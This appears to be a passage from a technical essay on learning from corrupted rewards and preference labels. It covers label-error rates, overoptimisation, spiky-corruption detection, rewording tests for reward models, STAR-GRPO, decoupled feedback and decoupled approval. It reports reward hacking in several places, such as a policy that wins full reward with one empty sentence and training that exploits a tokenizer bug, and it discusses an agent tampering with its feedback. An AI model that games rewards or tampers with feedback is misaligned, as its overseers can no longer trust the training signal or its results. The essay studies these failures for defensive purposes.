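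A flagged label is improbable, but not certainly wrong. Corrupt labels can be identified most reliably when one response is clearly better than the other. If two responses differ by one point, 27% of sound labels will favour the worse response, so a label that does so is only weak evidence of corruption. If they differ by five points, only 0.7% will. Among 1,000 such comparisons, we would expect about seven labels to favour the worse response, and if 50 did, most of them would be corrupt.

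Bukharin and colleagues also prove a bound for a finite set of prompts and responses. With s corrupt labels out of n, the average squared error in the estimated rewards and corrections is at most a constant times

(s + number of prompt-response pairs) / n

The error goes to zero if n grows faster than the number of corrupt labels. The bound requires each label's true correction and the rewards to be limited in size. It is weaker evidence of identification than it looks, because the theorem sets the penalty on corrections to the equivalent of λ = 1 in the rule above. At that value the logarithm is minus infinity, so the method never flags a label. The theorem shows that ordinary fitting can tolerate a few errors of limited size.

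The evidence that the method finds wrong labels is experimental. In simulated robot tasks where Bukharin and colleagues knew the true reward, wrong labels were much more common among the flagged comparisons than among the others. With moderately noisy labels, a one-legged robot called Hopper trained with the method achieved 65% of the return it would get from training on the true reward, compared with 41% under ordinary training. The benefit was small when errors were no longer rare. When Bukharin and colleagues reversed the labels on the clearest quarter of comparisons, a running robot called HalfCheetah achieved 21% of its true-reward return with the method and 9% without it.

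On two sets of real human preferences, the method flagged 1.2% of labels for dialogues and 10.8% for summaries. Claude 3, a language model used as an independent judge, agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the rest. The flagged percentages depend on the chosen λ, so they are not error rates. They also leave out any mistake that most annotators share. If most people prefer the longer answer whatever it contains, the fitted scores will reward length, and the method will flag the labels of the careful minority.

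Newer methods limit the damage without trying to find the wrong labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who reverses up to a known number of labels in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simple class of policies, the effect of reversing a label depends only on how much the two responses differ in the model's features. Developers can calculate this before training and without trusting any label. They then drop or down-weight the comparisons whose reversal would do the most harm. Like quantilisation, this sacrifices some good data to guarantee a limit on the influence of corrupted data.

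All these guarantees weaken as the number of wrong labels grows. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that tries to improve the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Their regret bound has one term for ordinary uncertainty and another that grows in proportion to the number of reversed labels. Focusing on the worst 10% multiplies the uncertainty term by about 3.2 and the corruption term by 10, since errors on rare bad outcomes count for more. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), the best possible guarantees for learning from a fixed, partly corrupted data set also depend linearly on the corrupted share, at least in linear models. If that share stays constant, collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

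### How many preference labels are wrong?

Published agreement rates suggest that doubtful labels are common. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of legal questions for testing reward models, people who independently labelled the same pairs agreed about 80% of the time. For HH-RLHF, a widely used set of dialogue comparisons, researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

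People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In a test described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. When their first preference had been only slight, they chose the same response in 17 of 29 cases.

Error rates can be estimated from agreement rates with a simple model. If every comparison has a right answer and two people err independently with the same probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 80% then implies that each person is wrong about 11% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies nearly 25%.

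Those figures overstate corruption, because many disagreements concern close calls, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts divided opinion. Discussion can settle other disagreements. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators with doctorates who ranked research reports agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Careful procedures can also produce much more stable labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) rebuilt its preference pairs from the verdicts of different language-model judges, and only 1.2% of the pairs reversed. This stability suggests that random error is low, but the judges may share mistakes.

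Some label errors are systematic. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another popular data set, affected the choice of preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People discovered it by reading the data, months after its release. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, to the way its makers built some of the chat questions. They paired responses from two models and marked the one from the model with the higher overall success rate as better. People checked the ranking, but some of the preferred responses were still worse, including one that refused to role-play as a mountaineer on Everest.

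Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the accuracy of the resulting models fell by only 0.9 percentage points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), altering 25% of the training labels lowered a model's average on RewardBench from 0.843 to 0.828. The rankings remain usable, but such small drops make test accuracy a poor way to detect corrupt labels. Wu could detect even the 10% corruption statistically, but only by training several models or by comparing with a model known to be clean.

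The effect of errors also depends on where they fall. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, 40% of a small reward model's preferences changed if the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, compared with 23% if they were on the clearest pairs. People are least sure about close pairs, and wrong labels there are hard to spot, so outlier detection may miss the errors that matter most. This pattern may not generalise, because errors on the clearest comparisons alone nearly ruined the HalfCheetah robot's training.

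### How optimisation multiplies rare errors

A reward model's error rate depends on which responses it scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that existing reward models score around 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Training a policy also changes the set of responses, favouring those that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a flaw appears in 0.1% of a model's responses and the reward model gives flawed responses its highest score. If developers draw 1,000 responses and keep the best-scoring one, the probability that at least one is flawed is

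1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A flawed response gets the top score whenever one appears among the 1,000 draws, so picking the top scorer raises the share of flawed responses from 0.1% to 63%. With 100 draws, the share would be about 10%. A quantilising rule would instead choose at random among the 100 highest-scoring of the 1,000 responses. Since 1,000 draws contain one flawed response on average, this rule would pick a flawed one at most 1% of the time, but its expected score would be lower.

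Wu tested how well corrupt reward models select responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used reward models trained on labels with varying amounts of corruption to choose among increasing numbers of them. Wu then scored the choices with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. When half the labels had been reversed at random, they carried no information, and the selected responses were no better than random ones. Yet the corrupt model, which had learned to score partly by length, gave its choice a higher score each time the number of responses increased.

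Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier described the general pattern, known as overoptimisation. As a policy is optimised further for a learned reward, its observed reward keeps rising but eventually diverges from the true reward. High benchmark accuracy does not prevent this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training, because the outcome also depends on how the reward model relates to the policy and the training set-up.

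Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which accepted errors take over during training with a verifier. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and h the hacked share, the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − h). Training pushes p up, but correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of h) > (1 − h) × (growth rate of p)

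The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses are accepted. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 30%, the reward improves by ten points, but the proportion of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

Whether h grows depends on how the model's parameters link the different kinds of response. For each kind, there is an average direction in which a change of parameters makes it more likely. Write these directions as G for correct responses, H for accepted errors and N for rejected responses. The hacked share grows if and only if

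(H − G)·(G − N) + h‖H − G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The other term, hack bias, is never negative, and for given directions it increases with h, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

In a model with only three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable parameter for each, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2h. The hacked share then grows only if h exceeds one half, so rare errors would die out. But in a neural network, the same parameters affect many responses. If learning to answer correctly also makes a shortcut easier, leakage can be positive, and errors that are rare before training can become common.

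One remedy is to keep the policy close to the behaviour for which the reward was reasonable. *Correlated Proxies* replaces the count of corrupt states with the correlation r between observed and true reward under a base policy. The two rewards may differ without limit in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (observed gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

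Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the ratio of new to old probabilities, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. With r = 0.8, an observed gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With the same r, an observed gain of 1.2 and χ² = 9, the lower limit is −0.75, so the true reward may have fallen.

In the earlier example, selecting the best of 1,000 responses makes the flaw 632 times as common, which raises χ² to about 400. With r = 0.8, the observed reward would then have to rise by more than 12 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The usual Kullback-Leibler penalty is much less sensitive to this increase because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities.

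The researchers tested a penalty based on χ² in several simulations. The table gives the true reward under the base policy, after training on the observed reward alone, and after training with the form and strength of the penalty that worked best.

| | Base policy | No penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
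| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The penalised policies did better than the base policy in every case, but the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. Developers without access to the true reward would have to estimate r in some other way. For the language model, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and found that a policy could hack that model too if it was optimised against it hard enough.

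## When the true reward is smooth and the errors are isolated

In the earlier example of ten states, each observed reward was evidence only about its own state, so the agent could not use the eight accurate rewards to detect the two false ones. If similar states have similar true rewards, each observed reward is also evidence about similar states. A robot that observes a reward of 1 in the shower and about 0.3 everywhere else in the bathroom then has a reason to suspect that the shower's reward is wrong.

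*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) defines a class of CRMDPs in which an agent can use this kind of reasoning to find every corrupt state. The agent doesn't need to know how many states are corrupt, and it doesn't need evaluations of a state made from other states.

### What makes corruption spiky

The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states. Call a state sound if its observed reward is its true reward. A CRMDP is spiky if it meets three conditions:

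1. At least one state is sound.
2. True rewards change no faster than the distance: |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of states. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.
3. Corrupt states stand out. Two states are in violation if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. Every corrupt state must have more violations with sound states alone than any sound state has with all states together.

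Instead of counting violations, the agent can add up their sizes. Each pair then contributes

max(0, |O(x) − O(y)| − d(x, y))

The paper has "min" in this formula, but its text describes a sum of the sizes of the violations, which requires "max". With "min", a violating pair would add nothing to the sum.

Smoothness alone would not be enough to avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, because the mirror world's true reward, 1 − R(s), is exactly as smooth as R. The other two conditions rule out the mirror world, because almost all its states are corrupt and most of them don't stand out from their neighbours.

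### The algorithm on a small grid

Mancuso and colleagues test their method on a grid called Corners. The agent starts at the bottom right, and the goal is at the top left. The true reward is 10 at the goal and falls by 1 with each ring of cells around it. The other two corners have a true reward of 6, but the agent observes 11 there. The distance between two cells is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from one to the other (the Manhattan distance).

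| Observed reward | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 (goal) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 (true 6) |
| Row 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 5 | 11 (true 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 (start) |

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with an empty list of corrupt states.
2. Count each state's violations with all other states, and sort the states from most violations to fewest.
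3. Take the next state in this order and count its violations again, ignoring states already on the list.
4. If it has none, stop and return the list. Otherwise, add the state to the list and go back to step 3.

The top-right corner has an observed reward of 11 and the cell below it has 6. They differ by 5 but are one step apart, so this is a violation of size 4. The corner and the goal differ by 1 and are four steps apart, so they are not in violation. Each corrupt corner has eight violations, whose sizes add up to 17. The two corners are not in violation with each other, because both have an observed reward of 11. The start cell has two violations, one with each corner, and each remaining cell has one or none.

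The algorithm therefore lists one of the corrupt corners first. The other corner still has its eight violations, so the algorithm lists it too. The start cell comes next, but both its violations were with those two corners, so it has none left. The algorithm stops with exactly the two corrupt corners on its list.

In every spiky CRMDP, the algorithm identifies which states are corrupt, rather than only detecting that some are. The third condition puts all the corrupt states ahead of all the sound ones. Each corrupt state has at least one violation with a sound state, so the algorithm can't stop before listing it. Once only sound states remain, the second condition guarantees that no violations are left, so the algorithm stops.

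The agent can also estimate the true reward of a corrupt state. The goal has a reward of 10 and is four steps from the top-right corner, so the corner's true reward is at least 6. The cell below the corner has a reward of 6 and is one step away, so the corner's true reward is at most 7. Mancuso and colleagues replace the observed reward with the lower bound, which equals the true reward in this example.

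### Learning from one episode at a time

An agent rarely knows all the states in advance, so the online version of the algorithm examines one trajectory (the sequence of states visited in an episode) at a time. This requires a stronger third condition, that corrupt states stand out within every trajectory the agent could produce. If a trajectory contains only one sound state and one corrupt state, and they are in violation with each other, each has one violation and the agent can't tell which is corrupt. On Corners, an agent that walks along the bottom row to the corrupt corner has enough evidence, because the corner is in violation with all four other cells, while each of those cells is in violation only with the corner.

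An agent that has found the corrupt states may still not learn a good policy, because it may have to pass through states whose true reward it can only bound. Mancuso and colleagues prove that training on the lower bounds gives an optimal policy if some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. Replacing the observed rewards with the lower bounds leaves that policy's total reward unchanged and cannot raise any other policy's total above its true value. They call the assumption that such a policy exists very strong, especially where actions have random results.

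The experiments trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent trained on the observed reward went straight to a corrupt corner and stayed there, earning an observed total reward of 73 but a true total of 48. An agent with detection earned a true total of 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, but needed 57,000 episodes, 1.81 times as many.

A second grid, OnTheWay, has two more corrupt cells, placed so that the best route must cross one of them. This breaks the condition for an optimal policy, yet the true reward again totalled 48 without detection and 64 with it, though detection took 2.08 times as many episodes as the baseline. The condition is therefore stronger than necessary, at least on this grid. The paper's drawing gives the two extra cells a true reward of 6, but the rule about rings gives 8. The reported totals imply eight-step episodes,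 so a total of 64 is possible only if the cells' true reward is 8.

### Where the assumption fails

Both grids came with a suitable distance, but designers generally have to choose one, and its scale matters as much as its shape. If we multiply the distances on Corners by five, no pair of cells is in violation and the algorithm finds no corrupt cells. If we halve them, sound neighbours such as the 10 and the 9 beside it are in violation, and the algorithm lists sound cells as corrupt. Mancuso and colleagues suggest learning the distance from data, but fitting it to the observed rewards could make the spikes look like normal variation.

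Some true rewards also change abruptly. In a boat race, crossing the finishing line may be worth 1 and a position just short of it 0. If the algorithm measured the distance between states by position, the finish would look like a spike. The algorithm would then list the finish, the one state that matters, as corrupt and replace its reward with roughly 0.

Broad errors cause a different failure. Suppose eleven states lie in a row, one step apart, and all have a true reward of 0. If only state 6 has an observed reward of 3, it has four violations and no other state has more than one, so the algorithm finds it. Now suppose states 4 to 8 all have an observed reward of 3.

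| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

State 6, in the middle of the plateau, is now three steps from the nearest sound state, so a difference of 3 is within the limit and state 6 has no violations. At each edge, the sound state and the corrupt state beside it have two violations each. The algorithm lists states 3, 4, 8 and 9, two of which are sound, and then stops. States 5, 6 and 7 keep their false reward of 3, and the agent settles there. Adding up the sizes of the violations doesn't help, because the sums are also equal on both sides of each edge. The agent can therefore detect an error at each edge but can't tell which side is corrupt. If the observed reward instead rose and fell by 1 per step, there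 would be no violations.

### Cliffs in text and broad biases in reward models

For a learned reward model, a state is a prompt with a response, and the natural measure of distance is how much the text differs. The true reward often changes sharply between similar texts, since one wrong digit can spoil a proof. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model missing such a change. The model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but the score fell only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

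In this example the true reward drops sharply and the observed reward is smooth, the opposite of what the spiky CRMDP requires. The algorithm would not flag this reward model, but it would flag a better one whose score dropped sharply at the wrong word.

There are reasons to expect smooth scores from neural networks. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) argues that reward models built from standard components satisfy a Lipschitz condition on bounded inputs. The argument doesn't establish how steep the scores can be, and the condition applies to the numbers that represent a text rather than to its words. Some developers also train for smoothness. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds a penalty for changes in score between adjacent tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. The penalty reduces noise, because most tokens hardly affect a response's quality,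 but it may make scores less accurate at the few that matter.

Reward models do catch some sharp drops in the true reward. *RewardBench 2* found that they caught factual errors more easily when a language model had been instructed to insert them than when the errors arose naturally. Tests with planted errors may therefore make reward models look more sensitive than they are.

The best-known biases of reward models affect many inputs. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes length exploitation as one of the most common and best-documented forms of reward hacking in language models. A reward model that favours length can raise the score a little with every added sentence, on any topic, so the error grows gradually with length rather than appearing at isolated points. A bias towards agreeing with the user can affect every prompt in which the user states an opinion.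 If annotators share such a bias, their choices can also fit the Bradley-Terry model well.

Liu and colleagues measured how much style affects reward models by rewriting right and wrong responses in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of the time chose the right one 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing.

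### Rewording as a test

For text, we can keep one part of the smoothness assumption: two responses with the same meaning should have the same true reward, or nearly so. This treats a response and its rewording as 0 apart and assumes nothing about any other pair. If a response and its rewording get very different scores, at least one of the scores is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which one.

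Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to the test pairs of RewardBench. The changes included paraphrasing text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in programs. Because some changes, such as extra quotation marks, could reasonably lower a score, they changed both responses in a pair and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one.

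Wu and colleagues altered an existing test of reward models, and all ten leading models they tried became less accurate, sometimes worse than chance. In the original test's mathematics pairs, the right response always had its final answer in a box and the wrong one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of the models' apparent skill came from recognizing the format.

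Wu and colleagues then used the same idea in training. Their reward model learns from responses with known scores, and the training loss has an added term:

(score − target)² + α × (score − score of paraphrase)²

With α = 10, a gap of 0.2 between a response and its paraphrase adds 0.4 to the loss. The table compares this model with one trained in the usual way. The first figure in each entry is accuracy on the original pairs, and the second is accuracy on the changed pairs.

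| Type of prompt | Usual training | Training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The new model's accuracy fell less in every category, even though most of the changes were unlike the paraphrases used in training. But it was less accurate to begin with, and on safety prompts it was worse both before and after the changes. When Wu and colleagues used each model to choose among 64 responses, or trained a policy on the chosen responses, a language-model judge preferred the new model's results in up to 59% of cases. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so some differences in score may reflect real differences in meaning.

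### Consistent scores can still be wrong

A reward model that gives every response the same score passes any rewording test, so a useful test must also include changes that should lower the score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of change to test two process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed its score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by an average of 0.78 in one model, Qwen, but only 0.15 in the other, Skywork. Removing the question lowered Qwen's score by just 0.07.

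*RubricRobustness* reports similarly mixed results for language models that grade answers against expert-written criteria. It tests them on answers damaged by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text. The graders reliably caught reversed statements but often failed to penalise irrelevant text. A rewording test that kept each answer the same length would have missed this weakness. Designers have to think of a bias before they can write the change that exposes it. To test for a bias towards agreement, for example, they could change the user's stated opinion while keeping the question and answer the same.

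Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small policy on the process reward models' scores alone. With a smaller Skywork model as the reward, scores rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. With Qwen, the policy learned to write only one sentence, promising to solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mistakes, so it earned the full reward.

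They then reworded the solutions that the Skywork-trained policy wrote for new problems. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on style. The other 57% survived rewording, but most of it was also inflated, because the policy had barely learned to solve anything in training.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that the inflated reward lay in wide peaks rather than narrow spikes when they searched for text that raised the scores of flawed solutions. For the smaller Skywork model, the volume under the reward surface around such text was 2.2 times that around random text. This volume depends on a peak's height as well as its width, but it gives no sign that the false scores were isolated.

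### Two scores for one response

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves what comparing two scores for the same response can reveal. As in the mirror argument, a single score can't show whether it is wrong, because the observed score Y has the same distribution whether a second, sound way of scoring the response would give Y or Y − B.

The difference between the two scores is 0 if the observed score is right and B if it is corrupt, so comparing them reveals the error. But if the corruption adds the same amount to both scores, their difference doesn't change, and a test based on it does no better than one that ignores the data. The proof covers any number of versions of a response, so even scoring a hundred rewordings does not expose a bias that raises all their scores equally.

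Tian and colleagues use this comparison to modify GRPO, a training method in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. One inflated score raises the average and so lowers the training signal for the other responses. If seven responses score 0 and one has a false high score, GRPO gives each of the seven a training signal of −0.38, and reducing the weight of the eighth afterwards doesn't change that.

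Their method, STAR, therefore gives doubtful scores less weight before computing the group's baseline. In one experiment, a response keeps its full weight until its training score exceeds the comparison score by about 0.16. The weight falls to 0.49 at an excess of 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.3. If the eighth response had a weight of 0.07, the signal for each of the other seven would be at most 0.01 in size.

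Language models represent tokens by numbers, and in another experiment the reward model used a different numbering from the policy. The set-up passed the policy's numbers to the reward model without converting them, so the reward model scored a different text from the one a user would read. Ordinary GRPO exploited this error. The observed reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and the responses soon reached the maximum length. STAR also scored each response after converting it properly to text, and this second score rose from 3.1 to 4.9. However, STAR used the second score as its training reward in this experiment, so the improvement may owe more to the better reward than to the comparison.

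The experiment with medical questions is a better comparison, because both methods trained on the same reward. A language model scored each response against a list of criteria. STAR compared that score with one from another language model that was not given the criteria, and a third model judged the results.

| | GRPO | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
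| Criteria credited in training but not by the judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The independent score rose while the training score fell slightly, as we would expect if STAR had reduced reward hacking, but most of the gap between the two scores remained. All three judges were language models, so the comparison would miss any medical error they shared.

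## When a state can be judged from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. Nothing the robot observes in the kitchen can show that the reward it gets in the shower is false. The smoothness assumption lets the robot use the rewards of similar states as evidence. Designers can also change the feedback so that the robot can find out in the kitchen what the shower is worth, for example by asking the person cooking there.

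### Decoupled feedback

In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, an agent in state s receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and an observed reward for it, written O_s(s′). The reward is blank if the agent can't learn about s′ from s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where every reward is blank except the one for the state the agent is in.

An observation graph has an arrow from state s to state s′ whenever an agent in s can observe the reward of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every arrow leads from a state back to itself. With decoupled feedback, arrows from many states may lead to the shower, so an agent can observe the shower's reward from any of them.

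Extra viewpoints help only if corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives feedback, not on which state the feedback is about. Under this locality assumption, all feedback the agent receives in a safe state or an uncorrupted risky state is correct, and at most q of the risky states are corrupt. For example, a broken sensor may garble all the feedback a robot receives in the shower, including feedback about the kitchen, without affecting the feedback it receives in the kitchen about the shower.

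Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. From both states, the agent observes that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If either value were wrong, the feedback in both states would be wrong. At most one state is corrupt, so both values must be correct. An agent with ordinary feedback sees the same two numbers but can rule out only the possibility that both are wrong.

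| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | 0, blank | blank, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

The agent could determine state 2's reward from two viewpoints because they agreed. If it had observed a reward of 1 from one state and 0 from the other, it would have known that one of them was corrupt, but not which.

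### How many viewpoints are enough

The number of viewpoints needed depends on whether the agent wants to detect an error or correct it. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt. With only q viewpoints on the shower, all of them could be corrupt and give the same wrong reward, so the agent might not notice the error. At least one of q + 1 viewpoints must be sound, so a wrong reward always conflicts with a right one, and if all the viewpoints agree, their shared reward is true.

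Correcting a reward takes more viewpoints than detecting that one is corrupt. If up to q states may be corrupt, 2q viewpoints are not always enough, because q could give a reward of 1 and the other q a reward of 0, and either half could be corrupt. With 2q + 1 viewpoints, a majority are sound and give the true reward, so a majority vote finds it. For example, if two states may be corrupt, three viewpoints are enough for detection and five for correction. A single safe viewpoint is enough for both detection and correction.

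Everitt and colleagues use the majority vote to prove that some policy learns the whole true reward function in finite expected time. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that every state is visible from a safe state or from more than 2q states.

The vote settles what the feedback means, so the rest of the proof only has to show that the agent will collect it all. Let D be the expected number of steps that the best route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. By Markov's inequality, the best route to any state gets there within 2D steps at least half the time. An agent that picks among A actions at random will happen to follow that route for 2D steps with a probability of at least 1/A^(2D). Its expected time to reach a given state is therefore at most 4D × A^(2D). On each visit, it hears about any particular state with probability 1/|S|, where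 |S| is the number of states, and it has |S|² combinations of viewpoint and judged state to collect. The expected total is at most

4D × A^(2D) × |S|³

In the earlier example of ten states, the agent could reach any state in one step, so D is 1, A is 10 and the bound is 400,000 steps. The bound is loose because the agent in the proof moves at random. An agent that stayed in each state until it had heard about all ten would need about 300 steps on average.

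Once the agent knows the true reward, it faces an ordinary learning problem. Existing algorithms solve such problems with total regret that grows roughly as the square root of time, so regret per step goes to zero. Everitt and colleagues show that this also holds for the agent that reasons from probabilities, which could lose 0.9 per step in the ten-state example. In that example, two states may still be corrupt, but five viewpoints on state 10 would now reveal whether its reward of 1.0 was false.

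Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can often use fewer viewpoints if it works out which states are corrupt and ignores them. Because q limits the number of corrupt states, each one the agent finds leaves fewer that could still be undetected. If at most two states are corrupt and the agent identifies two through a vote about the shower, every other state must be sound, and any one of them is enough to judge anything else.

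### Evaluations, stories and demonstrations

Several proposed ways of teaching an agent provide decoupled feedback. In one form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally gives a careful evaluation of some situation. The agent can receive this evaluation while it is in the laboratory, where the designers have checked the channel, so each evaluation comes from a safe viewpoint. The theorem's condition then holds for every situation that someone evaluates.

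An agent could also learn values from stories, such as news reports, novels and films, which describe events and what people think of them. It can hear a story about almost any state from almost anywhere, so it could realistically have more than 2q viewpoints on each state. In a corrupt state, the agent might hear only stories about its own greatness, but the stories it hears elsewhere would outnumber them.

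Demonstrations are less reliable. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent acts alongside a person who knows the true reward, and it infers that reward from the person's actions. Each action mainly shows how the person ranks the states within a few steps, so each state can be judged from only a few others.

Everitt and colleagues construct a case where this fails. The agent can move to either of two states at will, or wait and let the person's action influence where they go next. Whenever it waits in state 2, it sees the person choose the action for staying there, yet half the time they end up in state 1. The person may want state 2 and succeed in staying there only half the time. Alternatively, the person may want state 1 and be choosing the action that leads there, which works half the time, while corruption in state 2 makes the agent misread the action. The agent would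 observe the same things in either case.

The person's actions in state 1 make no difference to what happens next, so they give the agent no information about the reward. All the evidence about state 2 comes from state 2 itself, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that considers corruption unlikely will conclude that the person wants state 2 and stay there forever, and if it is wrong, it incurs the maximum regret. Everitt and colleagues add that this example had to be much more contrived than the shower example, so agents of this kind may be less vulnerable.

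These conclusions apply to errors in the agent's senses. If the supervisor misjudges showers, the robot will hear the same wrong judgment in the laboratory, the kitchen and the hall. A bias in the choice of stories is also the same wherever the agent is. In both cases the error depends on the state being judged rather than on where the agent is, so adding viewpoints only makes the agent more confident of a wrong answer.

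### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that may be able to influence all of its feedback. Its method removes the agent's incentive to corrupt the feedback instead of trying to find which feedback is corrupt.

The agent learns from approval instead of reward. A supervisor rates an action by how desirable it is overall, including its later consequences. Since the rating already covers the future, training is myopic, meaning that it increases the approval of each action and ignores later feedback. At every step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, k. Training then uses the rating to make k more or less likely.

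Decoupled approval resembles a safer but slower arrangement in which the agent describes each action to a person and waits for a score before acting, so that the action can't corrupt its own score. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait, because at any given step, whether the agent tampers is independent of what it asks about.

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query:

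observed approval of k = δ(k) + c

Here δ(k) is the supervisor's real approval, and c is an offset that depends on the state the agent's action has led to. The offset can be of any size and can occur in every state, whereas Everitt and colleagues require most viewpoints to be sound. But the error must take the form of such an offset.

The offset then drops out of the average update. Policy gradient methods multiply the feedback by ∇log π(k), the direction in which a change of the policy's parameters makes k more likely. Because the agent chooses k independently of a, and c depends only on a, the expected update splits into two parts:

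E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is the sum over all actions of π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k), which equals the gradient of the total probability. It is zero because the total probability is always 1. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption. In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, so the offset varies with the action being adjusted and the expectation doesn't factor this way.

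Suppose an agent can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to all feedback. The agent chooses each action half the time.

| Action taken | Feedback if asked about working | Feedback if asked about the button |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

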